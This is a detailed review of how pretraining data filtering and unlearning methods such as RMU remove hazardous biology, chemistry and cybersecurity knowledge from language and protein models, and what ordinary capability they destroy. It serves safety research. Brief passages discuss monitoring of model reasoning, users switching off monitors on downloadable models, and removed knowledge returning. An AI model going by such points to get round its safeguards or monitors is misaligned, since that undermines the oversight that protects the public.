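Some facts have both harmful and harmless uses. Knowing how a virus enters human cells can help researchers block it or make it more infectious. This overlap is large in WMDP. Of its 1,273 biology questions, 228 are about dual-use virology, 233 about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and 228 about viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that vector research has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but they included it because they think wide public access to this knowledge would bring little benefit and could do harm. Removing these facts makes a model less useful to students as well as attackers, even if the removal method is more precise.

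Other harmless abilities suffer because the model learned them partly from the removed text. For example, a model can also learn from virology papers how to interpret experimental results or follow a laboratory protocol. The overlap is clearer in cybersecurity, where about 44% of WMDP's questions require interpreting assembly code, program functions or network packets, as programmers and network administrators also do. A model can learn such skills from many other texts, so a precise method could in principle keep them while removing the hazardous facts.

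Filtering should therefore affect facts more than skills. A model cannot learn a fact that appears only in deleted documents, but it can still practise interpreting results on millions of other papers. O'Brien and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their filter worked on hazardous biology, while other teams' filters did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour such as toxic language. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, whereas toxic language does not depend on such knowledge. If they are right, general scientific reasoning should also survive a filter for one narrow subject.

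Li and colleagues also ran side experiments in which they removed harmless subjects, and the results seem to fit this distinction. Removing law badly damaged performance on jurisprudence, which shares many facts with it. Removing physics changed mathematics scores only slightly, although physics relies on mathematics throughout. But the team had stripped most equations and exercises from the physics textbooks used as the forget set, so the experiment was a weak test of whether removing physics harms mathematical skill.

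Yi-34B lost 35 points on virology and 38 on computer security, but its overall MMLU score fell by only 2.0 points because these subjects make up a small part of the test.

### Biology after unlearning

The table shows how accuracy on four MMLU subjects changed when Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. Each MMLU cell gives the accuracy before and after, in per cent, with the share of above-chance score lost in brackets. The cells for the two WMDP tests give only that share.

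| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 (97%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (108%) | 50.0 → 34.3 (63%) |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 (11%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (8%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (2%) |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 (50%) | 84.0 → 46.0 (64%) | 80.0 → 58.0 (40%) |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 (4%) | 63.0 → 57.0 (16%) | 64.0 → 67.0 (8% gain) |

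Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B lost a larger share of their ordinary virology knowledge than of the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. After RMU, both did no better than guessing on virology questions that a medical student might see in an exam. All three virology losses are larger than the 10.8 points needed for statistical significance on 166 questions. Errors in the answer key cannot explain the losses, because both models scored well above chance on the same questions before RMU.

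College biology scores fell much less, but the test is too small to measure the loss precisely. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each gave seven fewer correct answers out of 144, and Mixtral-8x7B gave two fewer. If Zephyr-7B's two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 6 percentage points to a loss of about 16. A 16-point loss would be more than a third of its above-chance score. A question-by-question comparison might show whether the drop was more than chance. A net loss of seven answers would be statistically significant if no more than eleven answers had changed between right and wrong, but the published accuracies do not show how many changed.

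The losses in virology, computer security and college computer science are largest in Yi-34B, which had the lowest weight on RMU's retain loss, and smallest in Mixtral-8x7B, which had the highest (1,600). Mixtral-8x7B also kept somewhat more hazardous knowledge. Its removal on WMDP biology was 7 percentage points lower than Yi-34B's, while the share of virology it lost was 45 points lower. This would be a good trade for many developers if the higher weight caused it, but only an experiment that varied the weight within one model could show that it did.

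The older unlearning methods spread their damage differently. The next table gives the share of above-chance score that Zephyr-7B lost with each method.

| Method | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 11% | 55% | 32% | 24% | 30% | 28% |
| SCRUB | 51% | 44% | 34% | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| SSD | 35% | 53% | 50% | 47% | 33% | 60% |
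| RMU | 84% | 97% | 11% | 83% | 50% | 4% |

RMU was the most selective of the four methods, but it also did the most damage to the model's knowledge of virology and computer security. LLMU lowered the college biology score about three times as much as the hazardous biology score, so it failed as a safeguard and still harmed ordinary users. SCRUB preserved the most virology knowledge, but it left half of the hazardous biology and almost destroyed the model's ability to converse. A virologist and a historian would therefore rank these methods differently, and MMLU's average mostly reflects the needs of people outside the affected fields.

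A retain set closer to the forget domain might protect virology, but the biology set that Li and colleagues collected would probably not have protected all of it. They sampled general biology papers and used keywords to exclude the topics of the WMDP questions. This would also exclude ordinary virology papers that mention those topics, even though those papers most need protection. Researchers would have to decide paper by paper which virology a model should keep.

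Unlearning can also impair a model's ability to use information about a subject that is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could find an answer in the abstract of a hazardous biology paper. But when the team added circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains small adapters to redirect the model's activations on hazardous text, the models had trouble answering correctly even with the answer in the prompt. This is useful against someone who supplies a dangerous paper and asks for help with it, but it could also hinder a vaccine researcher who wants a summary of the same paper.

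### Biology and medicine after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues' score for benign biology covers MMLU's high-school and college biology questions but excludes virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP. A multiple-choice score cannot distinguish whether a drop in those two subjects means that the filter worked as intended or that it removed harmless knowledge. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of knowledge that everyone agrees a model should keep, but they are the subjects in which RMU did most of its damage to biology. The score therefore cannot be used to tell whether filtering preserves introductory virology better than unlearning does.

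On costs, the team concludes only that there was "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities", which is compatible with some loss in biology. The general MMLU results do not rule out such a loss either. The weak filter lowered the overall score by only 0.1 points in the main results, but a ten-point fall in both biology subjects would have lowered it by just 0.3, and a small gain elsewhere could hide most of that.

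Medicine is even harder to assess because the team's score for "non-bio" knowledge combines anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine with 49 other subjects. A filter that deletes documents containing two terms such as "immunosuppressive therapies" and "memory B cells" could lower accuracy in these four subjects. If accuracy in all four fell by ten points, an equally weighted average of the 53 subjects would fall by only about 0.75 points. A developer of a medical assistant would need the four scores separately.

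Anthropic's experiment found no significant drop in biology and chemistry, but a filter that removed as much hazardous knowledge as RMU might cost more.

Rathi and Radford tested more strictly whether a model can keep its knowledge of biology when a large neighbouring subject is removed, because they tried to remove all of medicine. Their filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States licensing exam. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, but Rathi and Radford did not consider the loss noticeable.

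This suggests that a model's knowledge of biology does not depend heavily on medical text, at least at the level of school and college exams. Medical papers explain much of cell biology, but so do textbooks and web pages about plants, animals and microbes. The result does not rule out a modest loss, since MMLU has few biology questions. It also does not show how well a model could keep virology and medical genetics if a developer wanted to remove only the hazardous part, because both subjects counted as medicine.

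Their other test shows more directly what ordinary people would lose. They asked the models common health questions from HealthSearchQA, which is based on consumer searches, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Answers from token-filtered models were a quarter as likely to be coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as likely to be correct. On everyday instructions unrelated to medicine, the same models did about as well as the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a weaker effect on the health answers. The filter was meant to remove medical knowledge, so it worked, but the answers to few of these questions could help anyone cause harm. A developer who removes a whole field to be sure of removing its dangerous part would impose a similar loss on the public.

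### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Biologists also use language models that learn from proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. During pretraining, an algorithm hides some of the letters and the model learns to predict them. The trained model can help estimate which mutations would damage a protein, or which parts of the chain touch when it folds. Some of these abilities could help someone design a more dangerous virus, and developers usually release the weights of these models.

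Some developers have therefore removed viral data from training. The training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins. No comparable measurement exists for Evo 2 because nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

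Maiwald and colleagues ran the paired comparison on ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They pretrained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. The widest of their four filters removed all viral proteins and any close relatives among non-viral proteins, or 4.8% of database entries. The second removed only the viral proteins, the third only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the narrowest only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of entries.

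They first measured how well the models predicted hidden amino acids, using cross-entropy loss in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). On a sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats, which means the typical probability a model gives to the correct amino acid changed by less than 1%. An equivalence test showed that the change was within a margin of 0.02 nats, which is much stronger evidence than the usual finding of no significant difference. By comparison, in models with 650 million weights, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, lowering that probability by about 15%.

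The second test compared predicted and measured effects of mutations, using ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory results. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations exactly as the experiment did and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. In the largest models, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins but barely changed it across 186 experiments on non-viral proteins. The loss on viral proteins was 0.068 in models with 650 million weights and was not statistically significant in smaller models.

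Slightly more than half of this loss was in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, whose correlation fell by 0.342 across six experiments. The correlation for flaviviruses, which include dengue and Zika, fell by 0.294, but with only three experiments the team could not be sure the decline was real. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018 across nine experiments. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the unfiltered model predicted hidden amino acids best in retroviruses, so it had more to lose there. ESM-2 models are also relatively weak on viral proteins. A small loss may therefore mean that the unfiltered model had learned little about a virus family, and a better model might lose more.

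A third test measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model and raised it on non-viral ones by 0.6 points. One possible reason for the gain is that every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more non-viral proteins.

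The narrower filters come closest to a test of adjacent knowledge. In models with 650 million weights, they mainly harmed predictions for the virus families whose proteins they had removed, with little effect on other viruses. The average loss on viral proteins was 0.102 nats with the narrowest filter and 0.161 with the widest, even though the widest removed 42 times as many entries. A developer worried about human pathogens could therefore use a narrow filter and keep most of the model's ability to work with viruses that infect bacteria (bacteriophages).

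Some abilities carried over between viral and non-viral proteins. In the larger models, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of how well the protein or virus functions. Stability depends largely on physical principles that apply to all proteins, which would explain why models can learn about it from non-viral examples. In another experiment, further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone improved the largest model trained with the widest filter. Its average correlation on held-out viral experiments rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. This carry-over helps preserve general usefulness, but it also limits how completely a filter can remove a subject that follows the same principles as the remaining training data.

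Filtering text may harm other capabilities more than these results suggest. Nearly every protein in the database is labelled with its organism, so the team could define its filters without training a classifier, whereas a web page can mix hazardous virology with a biography or a public-health notice. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs. Their average over 3,000 non-viral proteins could hide a loss among the few that closely resemble viral ones. Viral knowledge also has legitimate uses, and the non-viral scores do not measure its loss, which would mostly affect people such as vaccine designers.

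### Computer security

Computer security is the clearest case of removal harming knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep. Li and colleagues give the fact that ransomware is a type of malware as an example of harmless knowledge, but RMU removed 40 to 64% of the above-chance score on MMLU's general computer security questions. Although the test has only 100 questions, the drops of 20 to 38 points are well above the 13.9 points needed for significance. No change in college computer science scores was significant, so the damage seems to have stayed mostly within security.

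The choice of forget text helps explain this. Li and colleagues' search terms for it included "fuzzing", "dynamic analysis", "network sniffing" and "firewall bypass". Fuzzing means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and software companies use it to find faults before attackers do. Dynamic analysis means observing a program while it runs, which defenders also do to study malware. Even passages with detailed attack instructions contain the vocabulary and tools of defensive work.

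The team's computing retain set would not have solved the problem. Its search terms were data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming, none of which is specific to security. To protect defensive knowledge, developers would need to add material on patching, malware analysis, responding to break-ins and similar subjects. However, RMU worked less well when its retain set resembled the forget set, so adding this material might bring back some of the hazardous knowledge.

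Multiple-choice questions also miss much of what programmers and security staff need from a model. A model may know the definition of a buffer overflow but fail to find one in a large program, or the reverse. Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for writing secure code, reviewing a change or repairing a vulnerability. A stable score in college computer science is weak evidence that the model kept these abilities. A better test would be to give the original and the unlearned model the same faulty programs and compare how many each repairs.

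The two main document-filtering projects provide no evidence about computer security, because neither tried to remove knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues even used WMDP's cybersecurity texts as examples of documents their classifier should keep.

Filtering may also suit cybersecurity less well than biology. Much of an attack depends on understanding how a program works, which a model can learn from any large collection of code. Deleting texts about hacking would remove the names of tools and known techniques, but a strong programming model might still work out how to exploit a fault. Deleting enough code to prevent that would ruin the model for programmers. This argument relies on the overlap between hacking and programming skills, and an experiment could show that factual knowledge matters more than assumed here.

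Approved security staff would avoid this loss by using GRAM's cybersecurity module, but it is unclear how much capability users without the module would lose, because Roland and colleagues did not test neighbouring subjects separately.

### Chemistry

Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their removal experiments because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities. They judged this without measuring the damage, so their decision is not evidence that it would occur.

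The contents of WMDP's chemistry test may explain why they hesitated. Of its 408 questions, 127 cover general knowledge of dangerous materials and their properties, 78 cover synthesis, 19 purification and 21 the analysis of products. These four categories make up 60% of the test and draw on ordinary chemistry work. Spreading a poison requires knowing its vapour pressure and solubility, as does storing it safely or cleaning up a spill.

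The 41 questions on obtaining materials, 65 on deploying a weapon and 15 on avoiding detection are easier to separate from harmless chemistry. A developer could try to remove only the knowledge these questions test and keep knowledge of reactions and properties. The model would lose less general chemistry, but an attacker could still get much of the technical information from it. The result would also be hard to measure, because a test with these 121 questions would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

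The biology and cybersecurity experiments provide some indirect evidence, because Li and colleagues also gave the chemistry test to those models. RMU left Zephyr-7B's score unchanged at 45.8%. Yi-34B fell from 58.6% to 55.4% and Mixtral-8x7B from 55.2% to 54.7%, but neither drop is significant if the scores are treated as independent. Hazardous chemistry therefore seems to share little with hazardous biology where RMU intervenes. A developer who removes only hazardous biology can expect to keep most of the hazardous chemistry, including the parts that ordinary chemists use, and would have to target the chemistry directly to remove it.

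The older methods were less selective here too. On Zephyr-7B, LLMU lowered the above-chance chemistry score by 21%, SCRUB by 26% and SSD by 58%, although chemistry was not a target. Only SSD's drop of 12 points exceeds the 6.9 points needed for significance.

Anthropic's filter comes closest to a direct test for chemistry, since chemical weapons were among its targets. But the published result combines several kinds of hazardous knowledge and does not show how much of what was removed was chemistry. A convincing test would report hazardous and ordinary chemistry separately and include practical questions, such as those on laboratory safety, industrial synthesis and the treatment of poisoning.

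## Whether the cost changes with model size, and what developers of released models report

All the filtering results described so far come from models with at most 7 billion weights. Developers worry about hazardous knowledge mainly in much larger models, so they need to know whether filtering harms other capabilities more or less as models grow. Three teams have trained series of filtered and unfiltered models of increasing size. In all three series, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as size increased, while the measured loss on other material stayed small. However, there is less evidence about other material, and none of the series goes beyond 5 billion weights. The loss in other capabilities is even harder to determine for released models, because a developer that trains only the filtered version has no unfiltered version to compare it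 with.

### Measuring a loss in training compute

Small models score close to guessing on most exam questions, so accuracy is a poor measure for a series that includes them. Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice tests on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered versions were too weak for the tests to show an effect. To compare sizes they used compute slowdown, which converts a loss in text prediction into an amount of training. The calculation has four steps:

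1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and record each one's training compute and its cross-entropy loss on a set of test texts, such as medical articles.
2. Plot loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, and join the points into a curve.
3. Train a filtered model with compute C_f and measure its loss on the same texts.
4. Find the compute C_b at which the curve for unfiltered models reaches that loss.

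The compute slowdown is C_f ÷ C_b. (The paper's appendix inverts this fraction, but the headline figures use the version given here.) In the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

By a rough calculation, the factor of 7,000 means that the largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model an eightieth of its size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Rathi and Radford say that they trained the model compute-optimally, and elsewhere they describe 4.8 billion tokens as four times the optimum for 61 million weights. The optimum is therefore about 20 tokens per weight, or 36 billion tokens for the largest model, so its training took about 6 × 1.8 billion × 36 billion ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations.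 Dividing by 7,000 gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is enough to train a model of 22 million weights at 20 tokens per weight.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, the smallest model in the series, with 61 million weights, took about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, several times more than the unfiltered model in the example would need. The figure therefore seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model, unless Rathi and Radford also used a model of 13 million weights that they trained for a classifier experiment. Without any extension, the series would still support an enormous slowdown, of at least about 900 times.

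Slowdowns are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute and the exponent is chosen only for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% higher. The same arithmetic matters more for the subjects a model should keep. If filtering raised the loss on biology by just 1%, the developer would need 22% more compute to make up for it. Few multiple-choice tests could detect such a small rise in loss.

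The compute ratio that Roland and colleagues use for GRAM, the method with detachable modules, runs in the opposite direction. They record how an unfiltered model's loss falls during its own training run, and fit a smooth curve to it. If s(L) is the number of steps at which that curve reaches loss L, then

compute ratio = s(loss of the altered model) ÷ s(final loss of the unfiltered model)

The slowdown is roughly the reciprocal of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.94 means a slowdown of about 1.06-fold, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a ratio of about 0.0001.

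The conversion is only rough because the two measures use different baselines. Roland and colleagues compare the altered model with an unfinished run of the same size, while Rathi and Radford compare it with smaller, fully trained models. A small model usually needs less compute than a large one to reach a modest loss, so the same damage should look milder as Roland and colleagues' compute ratio than as Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown.

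### What happened as the models grew

The table summarises the three series.

| Removed material | Method | Model sizes (weights) | Training data | Removed side | Retained side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Token and document filtering | 61 million to 1.8 billion | About 20 tokens per weight | Slowdown grows, to more than 7,000 (tokens) and about 30 (documents) | At 1.8 billion, a slight drop in biology and none in other subjects |
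| Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | Filtering, GRAM and adapters | 50 million to 5 billion | About 20 tokens per weight | Compute ratio falls | Compute ratio on general text and virology roughly steady |
| Viral proteins | Filtering | 8 million to 3 billion | About 315 billion tokens at every size | Losses grow on all three tasks | Prediction loss on non-viral proteins within 0.008 nats at every size |

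In the medical series, the filtered models also improved on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. Rathi and Radford give the 7,000-fold and 30-fold figures for medicine only. They measured accuracy on subjects the models should keep at only one size, 1.8 billion weights, so those scores cannot show whether the cost changes with size. Their test with everyday instructions also used only one size, and the filtered models did very slightly worse in a single run.

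Token filtering with loss masking can make a model worse at biology for two reasons. The model no longer learns biology from predicting medical words, and the classifier wrongly masks some harmless words. Both problems may persist in a larger model, though it may learn enough from the remaining text for them to matter less.

Filtering also makes models worse at recognising the removed subject, which they need to do in order to refuse questions about it, but this loss shrinks with model size. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the activations of filtered models to separate medical from non-medical words. The classifiers worked less well on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

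Running the filter also takes computation. A classifier uses about two operations per weight on each token it reads, while training uses about six. The classifier that labelled the tokens is a pair of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. If its stated size of 224 million weights covers both, running it over the corpus takes about 4% as much compute as training the model with 1.8 billion weights. If each of the pair has 224 million weights, it takes about 8%. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on the same corpus, the share would be about 0.2% or less in both cases.

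Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes. Each version compared kept general text and virology and had the other three subjects removed. They describe the filtered models' scores on the kept material as consistent across sizes, while scores on the removed subjects fell. GRAM and the adapters both gave results close to those of filtering. To explain the pattern, they suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which it can get from other text, while a larger model has already learned those features, so more of its further improvement depends on facts specific to the subject.

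Each subject made up 0.25 per cent of the general data at every model size, so the amount of specialised text also grew with the models, from about 2.4 million tokens per subject for the smallest to 250 million for the largest. An unfiltered model with 5 billion weights therefore had about a hundred times as much cybersecurity text to learn from as one with 50 million. At every size, though, the filter removed too little text to do much harm to general capabilities.

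A change in the training procedure makes the steady retained scores harder to interpret. Below 5 billion weights, the unfiltered baseline was trained with different kinds of text mixed within each step, but the filtered, GRAM and adapter models were not. At 5 billion, all of them were. The team's test at 200 million weights showed that leaving out this mixing makes even an unfiltered model 5% worse on general text. The smaller filtered models may therefore have lost some ability for reasons unrelated to filtering, and the change at 5 billion could have hidden a real increase in the ability lost to filtering.

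The change also affected GRAM's virology score, which rose well above the trend at 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues had been training GRAM on extra copies of the specialised text to compensate for the lack of mixing, and they did not reduce the number of copies when they introduced mixing. They mark the result as anomalous and plot their guess at the correct value beside it. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion weights, compared with three at smaller sizes, so the evidence is weakest for the larger models, which matter most.

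The protein models provide the clearest evidence on how model size affects the capabilities meant to be retained. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so only the number of weights changed. Between 8 million and 3 billion weights, the average rank correlation with laboratory results on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. The filtered models thus gained 36% as much from the increase in size (95% interval 13 to 60%). On non-viral proteins the gains were 0.232 and 0.231, and the filtered models gained 99% as much (95% interval 96 to 103%).

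This comparison comes close to showing whether filtering harms a model's other abilities more as size increases, at least for one task. If it did, the filtered models would have gained less from scale on non-viral proteins, and the interval is consistent with a shortfall of at most about 4%. Results were similar for predicting which parts of a protein touch. Filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion, while precision on non-viral proteins rose slightly at the two largest sizes.

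The result also helps to interpret both text experiments, where data and model size grew together and either could have widened the gap on removed subjects. In the protein series, the gap widened even though the amount of data stayed the same, so larger models evidently learn more from the same specialised examples.

### Why much larger models may differ

In all three series, the researchers compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. A developer concerned about weapons also needs to know how much hazardous knowledge the filtered model has, which can rise with size even as the filtered model falls further behind the unfiltered one. The filtered protein models improved on viral mutations as they grew, and the filtered text models improved on medicine. A filter strict enough to keep a small model's hazardous knowledge below a fixed level may therefore be too weak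 for a large one.

If larger models need stricter filters, they could lose more of their other capabilities, because a stricter filter deletes more harmless text. This could happen even if the loss from any given filter were the same at every size. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of safeguards for models that anyone can download, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly extensive filtering. But a larger model can also learn more biology from the harmless text that remains, which would offset some of the loss.

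Rathi and Radford raise the related possibility that filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less effective, which they call U-shaped scaling. A sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter missed, or from examples in its prompt, which a search tool might supply. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues' models, with 6.9 billion weights, are the largest text models in the paired comparisons and took about ten times the training compute of the largest GRAM model. But the team trained only that size, so its results can't show whether the cost changes with model size.

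A larger model might also work out missing facts from general knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general facts from information scattered across their training data. They ask whether a model could gain unsafe capabilities from text that a filter had correctly judged harmless. Such inference is more plausible for software exploits than for the results of particular virology experiments.

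If reasoning can replace missing facts, it should help recover harmless ones as well as hazardous ones. A large filtered model might reconstruct parts of immunology that the filter deleted by mistake, and so lose less in adjacent subjects than a small model would. The removal of hazardous knowledge would also be less complete. None of the three series tests this, because the text models are far too small to reason at length and the protein models don't reason in words.

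Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful in that case. A model that has to work out hazardous biology step by step would write down much of its reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more opportunity to detect it and intervene. This would help a company that runs the model on its own computers. It would do little for downloadable models, because Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off any monitor that comes with one.

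Both text series also call for caution because they measure size effects by text prediction. Roland and colleagues defend the measure as a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks, but they acknowledge that it may give an incomplete picture. Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing any virology. When Roland and colleagues switched off a GRAM module, loss on text about its subject rose mainly on a small number of specialised words.

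An average over all words therefore understates damage to specialised knowledge, both the knowledge meant to be kept and the knowledge meant to be removed. Suppose a filter raised a model's loss by 20% on the 2% of words in a networking manual that carry the technical content, and had no effect on the rest. If the loss on those words was originally average, the loss on the whole manual would rise by only 0.4%. The effect on a network administrator could be much greater than the 0.4% rise would imply. Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by removing words unrelated to each subject from their test texts, which may partly explain why their slowdowns are so much larger than those in the GRAM experiments.

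The removed subjects are also stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and some of them, such as medicine and Lisp, are easier to separate from other text than hazardous biology is. The classifiers in these experiments detect knowledge of a subject, but a developer ultimately wants to remove the ability to do harm. Rathi and Radford note that some training examples improve an ability without containing the knowledge associated with it, so such a classifier would miss them. To catch these examples, a developer would have to delete text from subjects that look unrelated, and the effect on the model's capabilities in those subjects could be quite different from anything in the three series.

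Labelling may also become harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford built their labels with models much more capable than the ones they trained, but a company building the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. This could matter for judging which technical details would help an attacker, though it might not matter for recognising virology, which current models can do well. Poorer labels would force the company to choose between missing more hazardous text and deleting more harmless text.

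### Filtering in released models

Developers of well-known models filter their training data for safety. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use "basic data filtering", and cite documents from 2024 and 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's Llama 3. Maiwald and colleagues also say that data filtering is widely used in production models, and give examples from Google and Meta.

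Such filtering does not necessarily remove any dual-use science. Casper and colleagues report that developers commonly block websites with a lot of adult or toxic content, though they follow no standard practice. Such a filter could leave every virology paper in the corpus. When a developer says it filters harmful content, readers therefore can't tell how much ability the model lost in biology or computer security unless the developer also specifies the subjects and the amount of text removed. Casper and colleagues report that model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, often omit the amount of data filtered and the compute used for filtering, which they say makes precise comparisons difficult.

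The best-known negative result concerns gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI language models with downloadable weights. A review by Casper and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues, which found that one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. The review contrasts this with successful filters from O'Brien and colleagues and from Anthropic, and concludes that the success of filtering may depend on the details of how it is implemented. Casper and O'Brien, who both worked on the review, also led the *Deep Ignorance* project, so they have a stake in the method, but they report its failures as well as its successes.

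Such details also mattered in the earlier experiments. Anthropic's filter stopped working when its researchers added a second classifier, and Rathi and Radford's filter worked far less well when they started it partway through pretraining. The review doesn't show whether either problem affected gpt-oss.

An ineffective filter also provides no useful evidence of how much filtering harms other capabilities. A model that keeps nearly all its hazardous biology knowledge would be expected to score well in ordinary biology, but that does not show it would still do so after stricter filtering. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research as a whole that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but that it has not done so for some narrower scientific topics. If that pattern holds for commercial models, the filters that work will be the broad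 ones, which delete the most harmless text. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking.

Filtering mistakes are even harder to correct once a developer has published the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can recall downloaded copies, and the larger gpt-oss model had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. This is equally true when the mistake was deleting too much harmless text.

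Among released biological models, ESM3-open has published results for both viral and non-viral proteins, but Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison. Any language model that a developer trains only once has the same problem. Comparing it with its predecessor does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the two usually also differ in size, data and training method. A ten-point general improvement between versions could easily hide a two-point loss from filtering. A high MMLU score does not rule out a loss either, since the unfiltered version might have scored higher.

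Developers could estimate how much filtering weakens other capabilities without training a second full-size model. As the three teams did, they could train a series of small models with and without the filter and measure the compute slowdown on general text and on each neighbouring subject. Training one filtered and one unfiltered model at each of the six sizes in Rathi and Radford's series would take about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than 4% of the compute O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain a single model with 6.9 billion weights, and it would be a far smaller share for a leading commercial model. A developer would have to assume that the trend continues to full size, but it could publish the estimated slowdown for biology or computer security alongside the amount of text removed.

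## Unlearning and filtering compared on the same measure

Most of the losses described so far come from separate studies with different models and tests, but they can be compared as shares of the above-chance score. By this measure, the general losses from RMU overlap with those from document filters, so the common view that unlearning causes large losses and filtering almost none is too simple. The few experiments that applied both kinds of method to the same model also found little difference in general ability, but a much larger difference in how easily the removed knowledge comes back.

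### The published results on one scale

The shares in the table are calculated from the accuracies reported in the papers. The first three rows use the revised version of the WMDP paper. The CUT rows use the first version published by Li and colleagues, which had an earlier set of questions. The "second laboratory" is the team of Li, Wang and colleagues. The filtered models are from O'Brien and colleagues. Each filter has two figures because they tested the models on two corrected versions of the biology test. The first figure is for the version without guessable questions, and the second is for the version that hides the other choices from the model.

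| Method | Model | Hazardous biology lost | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 84% | 3.0% |
| RMU | Yi-34B | 89% | 4.2% |
| RMU | Mixtral-8x7B | 82% | 2.5% |
| RMU, second laboratory | Zephyr-7B | 90% | 9% |
| GradDiff, second laboratory | Zephyr-7B | 95% | 45% |
| CUT | Zephyr-7B | 89% | 4.5% |
| CUT | Yi-34B | 88% | 8.1% |
| Strong filter (list only) | 6.9 billion weights | 42% / 105% | 8.6% |
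| Weak filter (classifier added in annealing) | 6.9 billion weights | 50% / 84% | 0.5% |
| List and classifier in both stages | 6.9 billion weights | 43% / 93% | 5.1% |
| List and classifier, then list only | 6.9 billion weights | 35% / 98% | 8.8% |

Filtering can appear to lower MMLU scores more or less than unlearning does, depending on which rows one compares. The weak filter lowered MMLU less than RMU did on any model, and the strong filter lowered it more than RMU did in its original experiments. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered MMLU by 3% in one laboratory and 9% in another, a gap about as wide as the one between RMU's original result and the strong filter's. Only GradDiff, which relies on gradient ascent, is clearly in a different range.

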